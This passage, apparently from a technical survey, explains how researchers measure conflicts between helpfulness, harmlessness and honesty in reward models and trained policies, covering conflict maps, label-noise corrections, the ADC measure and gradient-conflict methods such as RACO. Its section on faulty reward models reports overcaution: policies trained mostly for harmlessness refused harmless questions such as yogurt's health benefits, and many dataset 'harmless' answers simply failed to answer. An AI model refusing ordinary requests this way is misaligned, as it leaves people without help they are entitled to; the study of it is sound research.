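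A researcher can estimate the confidence interval with the bootstrap, by drawing the same number of prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the average, repeating this thousands of times and keeping the middle 95% of the results. The researcher should draw prompts rather than pairs, because pairs from the same prompt share responses. If 200 prompts with six responses each have an average conflict rate of 60%, with a standard deviation of 25 points between prompts, the interval is about 60% ± 3.5 points. Treating the 3,000 pairs as independent would give ± 1.8 points, which is too narrow.

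### The map for six responses

The six responses about stopping a prescribed medicine give this map:

| Criteria | Spearman correlation | Pairs in conflict | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | -0.886 | 13 of 15 | 87% |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 0.714 | 3 of 15 | 20% |
| Honesty and harmlessness | -0.829 | 12 of 15 | 80% |

The helpfulness and harmlessness heads rank only two pairs in the same order. Both score R2 (instructions for stopping today) above R3 (the frank account of withdrawal), and R5 (ask a pharmacist) above R6 (the refusal with a false claim). The helpfulness and honesty scores conflict on three pairs. R3 scores higher on honesty but lower on helpfulness than R1 and R2, and so does R4 compared with R2. Because the map covers only one prompt, it can't provide confidence intervals for prompts in general.

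Only R6 is off the Pareto front, because R5 beats it on all three criteria. Compared with any single rival, each of the other five scores higher on at least one criterion. R3, the frank account, is on the front only because of its honesty score. R2 beats it on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so without the honesty head R3 would look strictly worse than R2.

A conflict rate does not measure the size of a conflict. Moving from R3 to R4 lowers helpfulness by 0.1 and raises harmlessness by 0.4, while moving from R4 to R5 lowers helpfulness by 0.2 and raises harmlessness by 0.2. Each counts as one conflict, although the first looks like a much better trade-off if the two heads use comparable scales.

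The raters' labels give a different conflict rate than the heads' scores do. Eight of the 15 pairs have one harmful and one harmless response, and the raters ranked the harmful one as more helpful in all eight. The other seven pairs are tied on harm. The conflict rate is 100% if the ties are dropped and 53% if they are counted as agreement.

### Conflict rates in labelled datasets

In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted conflicts in two datasets that label the same responses on several criteria. In 53.8% of BeaverTails pairs, the response labeled more helpful was labeled less harmless. In HelpSteer, which has no harmlessness labels, the conflict rate was 11.9% with three criteria, 15.9% with four and 17.9% with five. They counted a pair of responses as a conflict if any two criteria favored different responses, so adding a criterion could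 raise the rate but not lower it. A map with a separate cell for each pair of criteria avoids this problem.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared helpfulness with one other criterion at a time and dropped ties:

| Dataset and rater | Criterion compared with helpfulness | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, people | Correctness | 2.7% |
| HelpSteer, people | Coherence | 6.7% |
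| HelpSteer, people | Complexity | 20.2% |
| HelpSteer, people | Verbosity | 22.6% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | Instruction-following | 16.4% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | Honesty | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | Truthfulness | 19.2% |

Their 22.6% conflict rate for helpfulness and verbosity is higher than the 17.9% that Li and colleagues found for a conflict among any of HelpSteer's five criteria. A conflict between helpfulness and verbosity is also a conflict among the five, so the two teams must have prepared the data differently. Their treatment of ties is a likely reason for the discrepancy. Conflict rates from different papers aren't comparable without details of how each team selected pairs and counted conflicts.

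The conflict rate also depends on which end of a scale counts as good. If the criterion is brevity instead of verbosity, agreements and conflicts swap, so a rate of 22.6% becomes 77.4%.

Tsoi and Dönmez also report correlations between criteria, but they use only one response per prompt. Their correlation of -0.16 between helpfulness and verbosity therefore comes from answers to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the HelpSteer raters usually found the longer one more helpful.

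### Scores from a model trained for neither criterion

Reward models can replace labels in step 2, so conflict can be measured on new responses without collecting new labels. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026), Lee, Cho and Park took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned from example responses but hadn't been optimised for any of the criteria, and had it respond to test prompts. Two reward models then scored the responses. For helpfulness and harmlessness, both were built on GPT-2 Large, and each was trained on a different half of HH-RLHF. The table gives the share of response pairs that the two reward models ordered the same way, which is one minus the conflict rate.

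| Prompts | Criteria | Same order | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 26.0% | -0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 26.1% | -0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness and humour | 35.6% | -0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness and humour | 38.3% | -0.351 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | -0.191 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality (another reward model) and faithfulness | 43.8% | -0.185 |

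Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 74% of pairs, well above the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated, while the two summary criteria are close to unrelated. Lee and colleagues don't state whether both responses in a pair had to answer the same prompt, so differences between prompts may account for part of these figures.

They made these measurements to explain the results of MAESTRO, their method for training one policy that can reach many points on the Pareto front. Each prompt starts with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and training concentrates on the weightings on which the policy currently performs worst. One test prompt was a question about which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it added advice to check local laws and get a licence, and with all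 the weight on harmlessness, it refused.

Changing the weights had much less effect with the summary criteria. For many weightings, another weighting gave better results on both criteria. With the second summary-quality model, MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries whatever the weights, so its front shrank to a single point. Training a separate policy for each weighting spread the results only slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that when criteria barely conflict, there is little trade-off for any method to find.

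A policy can learn to write responses that are good on both criteria if such responses are common enough for it to find. If the two scores are independent, one response in 100 is in the top tenth on both. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of -0.65, fewer than one in 1,000 is.

The amount of conflict between two scores doesn't determine how hard their Pareto front is to learn. Helpfulness conflicts less with humour than with harmlessness, but when Lee and colleagues trained mostly on near-equal weightings, the front for helpfulness and humour collapsed, while the one for helpfulness and harmlessness didn't.

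### Reward models that are good at one criterion

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same tension by comparing reward models instead of responses. Their benchmark, RMB, tests how well a reward model judges helpfulness on 2,134 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 1,021 risky ones. Among the top ten reward models, those that ranked high on one criterion tended to rank low on the other, with a correlation of -0.57. Among models with a numerical output head, Eurus-RM-7B was the best on helpfulness but only average on harmlessness, while Starling-RM-34B was the reverse. They suggest that reward models may overfit to style, since detailed answers tend to score well on helpfulness and refusals on harmlessness.

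With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -0.9 to 0.1. Looking only at the top models also creates a negative correlation, because a model can reach the top ten by being excellent on one criterion or fairly good on both, but not by being poor on both. Across all 19 models in RMB's main results, the correlation between best-of-$n$ scores on the two criteria is about +0.55, because weak models tend to be weak on both. Some language models acting as judges also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety rules, which lowered their harmlessness scores for a reason unrelated to helpfulness.

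The RMB result is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off between skills. It also can't be used as a value in a conflict map, because a reward model could judge both criteria perfectly even if they conflicted on every response.

### What distorts a conflict map

The overall conflict rate depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on 75% of response pairs for risky prompts and 15% for ordinary ones, the overall rate is 45% when half the prompts are risky and 18% when only 5% are. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of prompt avoids this problem.

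Two criteria that usually agree can still conflict on some requests. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares answers tuned for helpfulness with answers tuned for honesty. For a prompt about how to scan files for credit card numbers, the helpfulness-tuned answer was a usable script, but it had a factual mistake and printed the numbers on screen. The honesty-tuned answer avoided both problems, and combining the two produced a better answer than either. For a prompt about what Real Madrid's president thought of Ronaldo's contract, the helpfulness-tuned answer added speculation about Ronaldo's future, while the honesty-tuned answer kept to the source.

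**Response length.** Two heads that both reward length will seem to agree, as with ArmoRM's uncorrected scores. If one rewards long answers and the other short refusals, they will seem to conflict. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of -0.5, and their correlations with length are 0.6 and -0.6. Holding length constant weakens the correlation between them to $(-0.5 + 0.36)/(1 - 0.36) \approx -0.22$. This correction can also remove some real conflict, since refusals are short because they withhold information. It is therefore useful to report the correlation both with and without the correction.

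Some scores are based directly on length. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses word count, up to 120, as a proxy for helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, and also scores conciseness. These two scores will conflict on many responses regardless of content.

Repetition can have a similar effect. Tsoi and Dönmez found that policies trained on UltraFeedback wrote up to about 970 words per response, and that over 95% of some policies' responses repeated a four-word sequence. ArmoRM scored these policies lower than the starting model on honesty and truthfulness, which looked like a conflict with helpfulness. When the researchers blocked repetition and had the same policies write new responses, average length fell by 59% and both scores in each pair rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The new responses may have been better, or ArmoRM may just penalize repetition. Either way,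 much of the apparent conflict depended on how the policies generated text.

**Errors shared by heads.** Errors that heads share through a common backbone can hide conflict between their scores. In the theory behind SMORM, Zhang and colleagues allow for a related problem, that errors in the overall label correlate positively with errors in each criterion's label. Suppose two true scores each have variance 1, and their correlation is -0.6. Each head adds an error with variance 0.5, and the two errors have covariance 0.3. The measured correlation is then $(-0.6 + 0.3)/1.5 = -0.2$, which is much weaker than the true correlation.

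Sharing a backbone can also exaggerate conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova found that neurons in a reward model that promote helpful behaviour often suppress harmless behaviour, and vice versa, so a feature that raises one score may lower the other even when nothing in the response justifies it. The distortion can therefore go in either direction, and only a comparison with separately trained models would show which.

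**Label noise.** Random errors in the labels make a correlation look weaker than it is. The reliability of a set of labels is the share of its variance that isn't error, and researchers can estimate it as the correlation between two raters who label the same responses independently. If the errors on the two criteria are unrelated,

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

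If the true correlation is -0.6 and the label reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the measured correlation is $-0.6 \times \sqrt{0.3} \approx -0.33$. Dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt{0.3}$ recovers the true value. Averaging three raters per label would raise the reliabilities to 0.75 and 0.82 and change the measured correlation to -0.47. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and a good approximation for rank correlations.

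Noise pulls a conflict rate towards 50%, so it raises low rates and lowers high ones. If the labels on two criteria are wrong at random on shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of pairs, the true rate $c$ appears as

$$c_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (c - 0.5)(1 - 2e_1)(1 - 2e_2)$$

Agreement between raters gives an estimate of each error rate. If two equally accurate raters agree on a share $a$ of pairs, their error rate $e$ satisfies $1 - 2e = \sqrt{2a - 1}$. In BeaverTails, agreement was 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness, so $1 - 2e$ is 0.50 and 0.47 respectively. If each label came from one such rater, the measured conflict rate of 53.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 66%. That is closer to the 74% that Lee and colleagues measured with reward models. Reward models learn from many labels, so they average out some of the random errors. The remaining gap could come from differences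 in the responses or from faults in the reward models.

The correction assumes that the errors are independent, so it doesn't work if a halo effect has hidden some of the conflict.

### What a negative correlation can mean

A negative cell may mean that the two criteria really oppose each other on these prompts, that the sample lacks responses that do well on both, or that one of the heads is wrong. These causes need different fixes, and it's impossible to tell them apart from the map alone.

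Some criteria conflict by definition, as the BeaverTails criteria do for the methamphetamine instructions. A better-written response cannot remove this conflict, so developers have to decide which criterion takes priority.

In the medicine example, though, there might be a better seventh response, R7, which explains that stopping suddenly can be dangerous, describes how doctors usually lower the dose, lists the symptoms that need urgent care and gives the user questions to ask their doctor. If R7 scores 0.95 on all three criteria, it beats every other response, and the Pareto front shrinks from five responses to one. The original 13 conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness remain, now out of 21 pairs, and the rank correlation is still negative, at -0.18, even though a policy that can write R7 has no trade-off to make on this prompt.

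Li and colleagues search automatically for responses that avoid the conflict. For each pair of responses on which the criteria conflict, they sample new responses from policies trained on different criteria, then have a language model criticise and revise them. They keep a new response only if it scores higher than both originals on every criterion. A successful search is evidence that the original sample was missing good answers. But the scores are derived from the trained policies themselves, so people would need to check that the new responses are better on every criterion.

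Evidence from trained models also suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness are partly compatible. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each criterion as a direction of change in a language model's weights. The two directions had a moderate positive similarity, and adding both to a model caused only mild trade-offs. Scores for responses to the same prompt can still be negatively correlated, because this similarity compares changes to the weights. For instance, both changes could make the model write more clearly but have opposite effects on how it responds to a risky request.

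A faulty reward model can make helpfulness and harmlessness appear to conflict when they don't. When Lee and colleagues put most of the weight on harmlessness, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?". The harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, but another harmlessness model, which hadn't been used in training, penalised them. At least some of the measured conflict on HH-RLHF therefore comes from a reward model that rewards refusals even when answering would do no harm. The nearly identical results on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails also suggest this. BeaverTails prompts mostly ask for something harmful, while HH-RLHF includes many ordinary requests and so should have less conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

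A faulty head can also hide a conflict. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, the harmlessness score comes from a classifier that checks for toxic language, but not for whether a response helps with something dangerous. The average score was already 0.999 out of 1 before training. Polite instructions for a crime could score nearly as high, so a near-zero correlation between this score and helpfulness wouldn't show that helpfulness and harmlessness are compatible.

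One wrong score can raise one conflict count and lower another. In the medicine example, the harmlessness head scores R3 at 0.3, below R2 at 0.4, although the raters judged R3 harmless and R2 harmful. Raising R3's score to 0.5 increases the conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness from 13 to 14, because R2 is the more helpful response. It also reduces the conflicts between honesty and harmlessness from 12 to 11, because R3 is the more honest one.

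## Measuring conflict by training on one criterion and watching the others

A conflict map describes responses that a policy has already written. Training changes which responses the policy writes, so a negative correlation between two scores doesn't prove that raising one will lower the other. Researchers can test this by training a model on one criterion and measuring how its scores on the others change.

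### From correlation to trade-off

A correlation does predict how training will start. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best possible policy gives each response its probability under the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ therefore means stronger training. If the reward $r$ is the helpfulness score $r_1$ alone, the average harmlessness score $r_2$ changes at the rate

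$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_2]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

The covariance has the same sign as the ordinary correlation, so harmlessness falls at first if the two scores are negatively correlated. But the formula uses the covariance among the responses the policy currently writes, and that covariance changes during training.

In the medicine example, the reference policy is equally likely to write each response, and training rewards only helpfulness. The table gives the average harmlessness score for the original six responses, and for those six plus R7, the careful answer that scores 0.95 on every criterion.

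| $\beta$ | Harmlessness, six responses | Harmlessness, with R7 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

In both columns, the two scores are negatively correlated at the start, and harmlessness falls at first. With R7 available, harmlessness then recovers, because R7 is also the most helpful response and the policy ends up producing little else. Without R7, harmlessness keeps falling towards 0.2, the harmlessness score of the most helpful remaining response.

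### Alignment Dimension Conflict

Wu and colleagues published a training-based measure of conflict along with their Hummer dataset. Wu and colleagues call it Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC), and they compute it on reward models with a single score:

1. Train a reward model on the whole dataset and record its accuracy $u_s$ on the test pairs for each criterion $s$.
2. Make one copy of the model per criterion, and train copy $i$ further on the data for criterion $i$ only.
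3. Record the accuracy $\bar u_{i,s}$ of copy $i$ on every other criterion $s$.
4. Set any gains to zero, square the drops and average them.

With $n$ criteria, this gives

$$\text{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \neq i}\big(\min(\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\,0)\big)^2$$

A constructed example with three criteria shows the calculation. Each cell is the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

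| Trained further on | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | -2 | -8 |
| Honesty | +1 | – | -1 |
| Harmlessness | -6 | 0 | – |

The average squared drops for the three rows are 34, 0.5 and 18, so the ADC is 17.5. The full table is more useful than this one number because it shows the direction of each effect. Training on helpfulness lowers harmlessness by 8 points, while training on harmlessness lowers helpfulness by 6. A correlation could not show this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

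Wu and colleagues measured ADC with reward models built on Llama 2 7B. The square root of the ADC gives the typical drop in percentage points.

| Dataset | Criteria | ADC | Typical drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.04 | 9.2 points |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.23 | 8.2 points |
| Hummer, ordinary sampling | 6 | 14.35 | 3.8 points |
| Hummer, hybrid sampling | 6 | 11.04 | 3.3 points |

With hybrid sampling, which draws more training pairs from the criteria on which the model is currently below average, HH-RLHF has 7.7 times Hummer's ADC and UltraFeedback has 6.1 times. With ordinary sampling, the ratios are 5.9 and 4.7. Wu and colleagues write that existing datasets have 8 to 10 times Hummer's ADC, but in their results the ratio exceeds 8 only when HH-RLHF is compared with a filtered version of Hummer, whose ADC is 9.62. ADC is calculated from squared drops in performance, so the differences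 look larger than they would unsquared. The typical drop for HH-RLHF is only 2.8 times Hummer's.

Conflict may cause only part of a drop in accuracy. A model trained only on harmlessness data may get worse at judging ordinary prompts, because the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF contains few of them. Hummer's six criteria all use prompts from UltraFeedback, so such forgetting should matter less there. Random variation also raises ADC, because the formula counts drops and ignores gains. If accuracies change at random with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the expected ADC is $\sigma^2/2$, or 2 for $\sigma = 2$, even without conflict.

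Hummer's low ADC also reflects its design, because Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose criteria that conflict as little as possible. Harmlessness isn't one of the six criteria, so the result doesn't show that anyone has reconciled it with helpfulness.

A separate test of harmlessness used prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful response. All the reward models initially preferred the harmful response about 46% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Training the HH-RLHF model further on harmlessness lowered this rate by 22.5 points, while training it on helpfulness raised it by 6.2. For the UltraFeedback model, training on instruction-following caused the largest increase, which the paper gives as 8.5 points in its results table and 10.4 in its text. The Hummer model's largest increase was 3.6 points, from training on accuracy,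 and training it on empathy lowered the rate by 11.7.

The effects on policies were smaller. When Wu and colleagues trained policies with these specialised reward models, the share of extremely harmful answers, initially about 12%, rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points for HH-RLHF, 1.4 for UltraFeedback and 0.4 for Hummer.

Removing conflicting pairs from a dataset can also remove useful information. Vu and colleagues compared their method for choosing which pairs to label with a version that skipped conflicting pairs and labelled the same number of pairs overall. They concluded that conflicting pairs can be useful training data. A policy can't satisfy both criteria on such a pair, so its error there tends to stay large, and their method favours pairs with large errors.

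### Reward models trained on one half of HH-RLHF

Tanwar and Atanasova avoided forgetting by training separate reward models on each half of HH-RLHF and on both together, instead of retraining one model. They started from three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models. They trained each combination of base model and training set with three random seeds, for 54 reward models in total. They tested these on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Two of the harmlessness tasks come from XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous.

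| Training data | Helpfulness tasks | Harmlessness tasks | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 51.3% | 30.5% | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness | 43.9% | 70.8% | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 50.4% | 60.6% | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The mixed models were about 1 point worse than the specialised models on helpfulness tasks and 10 points worse on harmlessness tasks. HH-RLHF has nearly three times as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones, which may explain the larger drop on harmlessness tasks.

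On XSTest, however, mixed training helped. The harmlessness models nearly always preferred a refusal and the helpfulness models nearly always preferred an answer, so each was right on only about half of the two tests combined. The mixed models averaged 75% and were the only ones that had learned to judge from the prompt whether a refusal was appropriate. Part of the apparent conflict between the two halves of HH-RLHF arises because each half alone teaches too simple a rule.

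Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, which is the share of test items that at least one specialised model gets right and the mixed model gets right too. If $C_{\text{help}}$, $C_{\text{harm}}$ and $C_{\text{both}}$ are the sets of items that the three kinds of model get right,

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{\text{both}} \cap (C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harm}})|}{|C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harm}}|}$$

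Average retention was 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks, so the mixed models failed on roughly four in ten items that a specialised model got right. Retention was highest, at 0.96, on an ordinary chat test and lowest, at 0.24, on a test in which the worse response is written to look better.

These figures exaggerate the loss. If two specialised models make opposite choices on every pair, one of them is always right, even if neither has learned anything. Retention then equals the mixed model's accuracy, and a mixed model that guessed at random would score 0.5. This nearly happened on XSTest's "should answer" prompts, where the mixed models had an accuracy of 63.9% and a retention of 0.68.

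The results on tests with misleadingly attractive responses also need careful interpretation. On four of these tests, the harmlessness models picked the better response 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% for the helpfulness models. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model harder to fool. But on two ordinary chat tests, the harmlessness models picked the better response only 16% to 18% of the time. A model that simply prefers the less impressive answer would do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. Models may learn this preference from HH-RLHF, since Chehbouni and colleagues found that nearly half of its "less harmful" responses were harmless only because they failed to answer.

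To look inside the models for the source of the conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova switched off each specialised model's most active neurons. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They take this as evidence that neurons serving one criterion often suppress performance on the other.

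A simpler explanation for at least some of these gains is general damage to the helpfulness models. They started far below chance on most harmlessness tasks, so almost any damage would move their accuracy towards chance. On a test of refusing dangerous requests, their accuracy rose from 0.2% to 14%, which is still far worse than guessing. Switching off the neurons also moved all the scores closer to zero, as general damage would.

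The neurons shared by the two kinds of specialised model are better evidence of interference. On harmlessness tasks, copying their activations into a mixed model gave an agreement score of -0.5, while copying those of randomly chosen neurons gave 0.375, so copying alone doesn't produce the negative score.

Even when a mixed model ordered two responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a specialised model's, which is also a drawback of mixed training but one that accuracy doesn't measure. If the gaps between the scores of the policy's responses shrink too, the policy will learn more slowly, as Razin and colleagues showed.

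These results come from small models and one dataset, and Bai and colleagues found that mixed training worked better in larger models. All 54 models also give a single score, which must combine the criteria even when they conflict, whereas a model with two heads could score them separately. The experiments show little about honesty, because the three kinds of model averaged 27% to 33% on RewardBench 2's factuality test, where guessing gives 25%.

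### Predicting which criteria improve together

Tsoi and Dönmez trained policies instead of reward models. They wanted to know whether two cheap measurements, the conflict rate and the correlation between scores, predict which criteria a policy can improve together. Tsoi and Dönmez used multi-objective DPO, which trains on pairs labelled for helpfulness and adjusts the loss for a second criterion. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, with

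$$z = \frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\big)$$

Here $d$ measures how far training has shifted the policy from the reference policy towards the more helpful response. The margin $m$ is the more helpful response's score on the second criterion minus the other response's, and $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. With $w = 1$, this is the ordinary DPO loss. With a lower weight, a positive $m$ increases the loss, so the policy learns more strongly from pairs on which the criteria agree. A negative $m$ weakens the push towards the more helpful response.

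For each pair of criteria, they trained one policy at each of five or six weights and used ArmoRM to score each policy's answers to 400 prompts. The table shows the number of weights at which both scores were higher than the reference policy's. For the last column, the trained policies and the reference policy generated new answers with a setting that discourages repetition.

| Second criterion | Correlation with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Both improved | Both improved, repetition discouraged |
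|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 3% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | -0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 18% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
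| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The last column counts any increase in the average scores. The column before it gives Tsoi and Dönmez's own counts, which seem to leave out small gains. In the complexity runs, for example, helpfulness rose at all five weights, but they count only two of these increases.

On HelpSteer, a dataset rated by people, the measurements predicted the results well. With 90% of the weight on correctness, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, helpfulness reached only 0.668, so training mostly for correctness improved helpfulness more than training mostly for helpfulness did. Brevity did trade off against helpfulness. With 90% of the weight on brevity, answers averaged 41 words and helpfulness fell to 0.573, while with 20% they averaged 217 words and helpfulness rose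 to 0.696.

On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, the high correlations and fairly low conflict rates suggested that honesty and helpfulness scores would both rise, but they never did. With 90% of the weight on honesty, honesty fell from 0.532 to 0.394 and helpfulness from 0.430 to 0.391. A trade-off would have raised at least one of them, so it can't explain this. Repetition is the more likely cause, since the average answer had grown from 234 words to 897.

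Discouraging repetition changed the result for two of the three UltraFeedback criteria. Instruction-following and honesty now rose with helpfulness at every weight, although honesty gained less than 0.02. Truthfulness still fell at every weight, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574, and was lowest when helpfulness had the most weight, as would be expected in a real trade-off. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that the UltraFeedback results were affected more because GPT-4's ratings follow length more closely than HelpSteer's human ratings do. They add that only an independent judge could show how much the answers really improved.

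With repetition discouraged, the conflict rate was better than the correlation at predicting whether both scores would rise. Both rose in six settings with conflict rates of 23% or less, and they failed to rise together in the one with a rate of 77%. The only exception was truthfulness, where the conflict rate was 19% but the scores didn't both rise. The correlation was a poor guide, since both scores rose in a setting where it was -0.16 but not in one where it was 0.81. It was calculated across answers to different prompts, and those answers were written before Tsoi and Dönmez discouraged repetition.

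They also retrained the reward model for the second criterion using only the conflicting pairs, which have a conflict rate of 100%. For instruction-following, this nearly produced a trade-off. At the two lowest weights on helpfulness, instruction-following rose slightly above its starting score and helpfulness fell slightly below its own. But the conflicting pairs were a smaller, different dataset, so the conflict rate may not be the only cause.

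Tsoi and Dönmez trained 11 policies on PKU-SafeRLHF, varying the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 and putting the rest on harmlessness. As the weight on helpfulness increased, the average helpfulness score rose from -2.2 to 8.5 and the average harm score from -2.4 to 13.2. The trade-off is clear overall, but three of the policies did worse on both scores than a policy with an adjacent weight. For instance, the policy with 70% of the weight on helpfulness was less helpful and more harmful than the one with 60%. Each policy comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

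A policy's scores can also fail to reveal a real conflict. Lee and colleagues tried another DPO-based method on BeaverTails, where their two reward models disagreed on 74% of response pairs. The policy's scores hardly changed when the weights on the two rewards changed, even after extra training. The method's inventors had reported a clear spread of scores with a larger model and longer training, so Lee and colleagues think their model was too hard to steer.

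### Conflict between gradients

Researchers can also look for conflict in a single training step. The gradient $g_j$ of the loss for criterion $j$ lists how quickly that loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. A step of size $\eta$ that follows only $g_1$ changes the second loss by about $-\eta\, g_1^\top g_2$. If that product is negative, the step improves the first criterion and worsens the second. Dividing the product by the lengths of the gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them:

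$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, meaning the angle is more than 90 degrees. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) converts the cosine to a scale from 0 to 1, using $(1-\cos\varphi)/2$. It computes this score for each attention head, a part of the network that passes information between tokens, with refusals of harmful prompts as one task and general benchmark questions as the other.

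Two criteria can improve together even when the cosine between their gradients is negative. For example, a model with only two parameters might have a helpfulness gradient of $(3, 0)$ and a harmlessness gradient of $(-1, 1)$. The cosine is -0.71, so a small step against the helpfulness gradient alone makes harmlessness worse. But a small step against $(1, 2)$ lowers both losses. With two criteria, such a step always exists unless one gradient is zero or the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A model is called Pareto critical if no small step improves every criterion.

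Yu and colleagues also stress that conflicting gradients cause problems only when one gradient is much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other more than expected. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that PCGrad lacks a clear objective at each step. Its own method, CAGrad, searches near the average gradient for the step that maximizes the smallest improvement across the criteria.

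The amount of gradient conflict also depends on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that gradients from different tasks interfere much more in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, than in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, so whatever the answers have in common largely cancels out. A cosine similarity between gradients measured under one method may not apply to the other.

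Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted CAGrad to language models. Their method, RACO, gives each criterion its own DPO loss and starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, $g_0 = w_1g_1 + w_2g_2$. It then finds the blend of the two gradients that the weighted sum serves worst and adds a correction in that direction:

$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}$$

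Here $\tilde G$ is the blend, and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. RACO also caps each gradient's coefficient in the blend at the user's weight for that criterion, because uncapped corrections tended to favour the criterion the user cared about less.

In the two-parameter example, with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, the harmlessness gradient alone is the worst-served blend, so the cap doesn't change the direction of the correction. Per unit of step size, the losses change as follows:

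| Update | Change in helpfulness loss | Change in harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | -6.6 | +2.0 |
| RACO, $c = 0.4$ | -4.7 | +0.75 |
| RACO, $c = 0.8$ | -2.9 | -0.5 |

The larger correction improves both criteria, but it improves helpfulness less than half as fast as the weighted sum does. Chen and colleagues used values of $c$ from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the model.

RACO provably converges to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, and ordinary weighted-sum training would also stop at these points. The correction can therefore change how fast training converges and which of these points it reaches, but it doesn't create new stopping points.

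Chen and colleagues first tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, with quality and conciseness as the criteria. The two criteria preferred different summaries in 60% of the 92,858 pairs. With 80% of the weight on quality, every method they tried on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. They measured each criterion by averaging

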